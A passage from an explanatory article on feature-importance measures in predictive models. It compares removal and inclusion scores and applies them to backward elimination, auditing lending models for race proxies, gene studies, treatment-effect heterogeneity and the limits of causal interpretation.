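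Features that overlap only partly require more care. The ten noisy measurements of one signal each have a removal score of 0.009, so deleting all features below a threshold of 0.01 at once would discard the entire signal. Step-by-step elimination with the same threshold deletes one measurement and then stops, because the remaining nine each score 0.011. With a threshold of 0.02, it deletes four measurements and stops at six. No single deletion lowers predictive power by more than 0.018, but together they lower it from 0.91 to 0.86. An analyst should therefore compare each reduced model with the original one as well as with the previous one.

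Backward elimination can also discard the best single feature. Suppose the target is a student's total mark on two exam papers, and the two marks are independent, each with a variance of 1. The features are the two marks and a teacher's estimate of the total, which has an error variance of 0.1. The two marks determine the total, so the estimate has a removal score of 0 and is removed first. If the analyst can keep only one feature, the procedure ends with the mark on one paper, which explains 1 of the 2 units of variance. The teacher's estimate alone would explain 1.9, and forward selection would choose it first.

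For random forests, Gregorutti and colleagues compared backward elimination that recalculates permutation importance after each deletion with a version that ranks the features only once. An earlier comparison had favoured ranking once, but recalculating gave better results in their simulations with correlated features. The difference probably matters most when features carry overlapping information, because deleting a feature greatly changes the remaining features' scores only in that case.

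### Finding proxies for a protected attribute

A lender can remove race from a model and still discriminate through features that reveal it. To find these features, an auditor can make race the target and calculate each feature's inclusion score. With removal scores, the auditor would wrongly clear postcode and school district if they carry the same information about race, because both would score near zero.

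Inclusion scores can miss features that reveal race only in combination, so the auditor should also measure how well all the features together predict race. If that joint score is far higher than every inclusion score, the auditor needs to examine groups of features. Even then, the scores show only that the features reveal race, not whether the lending model uses that information.

In a model of loan repayment, the removal score for race can be zero because the other features already contain the same information. A zero score is then a reason for concern, because the model can still use that information when race is removed.

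### Scientific studies

A biologist who wants to find every gene associated with a disease is asking question 1, so inclusion scores are suitable. With removal scores, the biologist could miss an informative gene because another gene has the same pattern of activity. If the biologist instead wants to know whether a new gene adds anything to ten known ones, the appropriate score is the new gene's gain given those ten. An inclusion score would also count information the new gene shares with them. Inclusion scores are also unsuitable if the biologist suspects that genes act only in combination.

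Scientific studies often test many features at once. If a researcher tests 40 unrelated laboratory results at the 5% level, two will appear significant on average. Burk and colleagues suggest that an exploratory study can limit the expected proportion of false findings among those it reports. When a study aims to confirm a claim, they recommend the stricter approach of limiting the chance of any false finding.

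### Which patients benefit from a treatment?

In a clinical trial, researchers may want to know which patient characteristics predict how much a treatment helps. The target is then the difference between a patient's outcomes with and without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same patient, so researchers estimate the average difference among patients with the same characteristics.

In *Variable importance measures for heterogeneous causal effects*, Hines, Diaz-Ordaz and Vansteelandt (2022) measure how much of the variance in this average effect a set of characteristics explains. They call the removal approach "leave-one-out" and the inclusion approach "keep-one-in". They warn that when characteristics are highly correlated, leave-one-out may understate their importance and keep-one-in may overstate it.

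For example, suppose the benefit of a drug is a constant plus the sum of two standardised measures of kidney function, which are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.95. Leave-one-out assigns each measure 2.5% of the variance in benefit, and keep-one-in assigns each 97.5%. A researcher who saw only the leave-one-out result might conclude that kidney function hardly matters, while one who saw only the keep-one-in result might ask doctors to collect both measures, although either is almost sufficient. *Variable importance for causal forests* (2023), which defines importance by removal, suggests grouping strongly dependent characteristics.

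Morzywołek and colleagues treat the two approaches as tests of different hypotheses. Keep-one-in tests whether the effect varies with a characteristic at all, and leave-one-out tests whether it still varies once the other characteristics are known. Leave-one-out is the relevant test for deciding whether to measure a characteristic in future patients who will have all the other measurements.

Ordinary importance scores for the outcome answer neither question. Age may be the best predictor of death, but if a treatment lowers every patient's risk by the same amount, age has no importance for the treatment effect. A characteristic with high importance for the effect also need not determine who gets the treatment. Hines and colleagues note that a treatment can benefit everyone even when the size of the benefit varies widely.

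Removal needs particular care when the data do not come from a randomised trial. If doctors gave a drug mainly to sicker patients, an analysis that omitted illness severity could make the drug look harmful. Hines and colleagues avoid this by first estimating the treatment effects with all the characteristics. They leave a characteristic out only in the next step, when they predict those estimates from the remaining characteristics.

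### Why no score shows causation

Even a treatment-effect score does not show what would happen if a patient's characteristics changed, because a trial randomises the treatment and not the patient's age or kidney function. Ewald and colleagues make the same point using the example of a doctor who may want to treat a disease as well as predict it. Symptoms are associated with the disease, but treating them does not affect it.

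Removal scores have this problem too, even though they take the other features into account. Suppose salt intake affects the risk of a stroke only by raising blood pressure. If the data include blood pressure, salt has a removal score of 0, although eating less of it would prevent strokes. Salt has a positive inclusion score, but so does grey hair, which is associated with strokes through age, even though dyeing it would not prevent any.

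Yasenov and Adams-Cohen likewise limit their measures to prediction, as do Burk and colleagues. Shapley importance has the same limitation, because it averages gains in predictive power. To learn the effect of changing a feature, researchers need an experiment or additional assumptions about what causes what.

### A short procedure

An analyst who does not yet have a specific decision in mind can begin with both scores.

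1. Calculate the inclusion and removal scores of every feature on data held back from training. Repeat the fits to see how much the scores vary by chance.
2. Compare the two scores for each feature. If inclusion is much higher, look for substitutes by removing the feature together with those that resemble it. If removal is much higher, look for partners by measuring the feature's gain when each of the others is already in the model.
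3. Once a decision is in view, score the feature or group against the features that will actually be available.
4. Before discarding anything, remember that a feature can score zero on both measures and still matter, as a copied staircase switch does. Delete one feature at a time, recalculate the scores, and compare the total loss with that of the original model.
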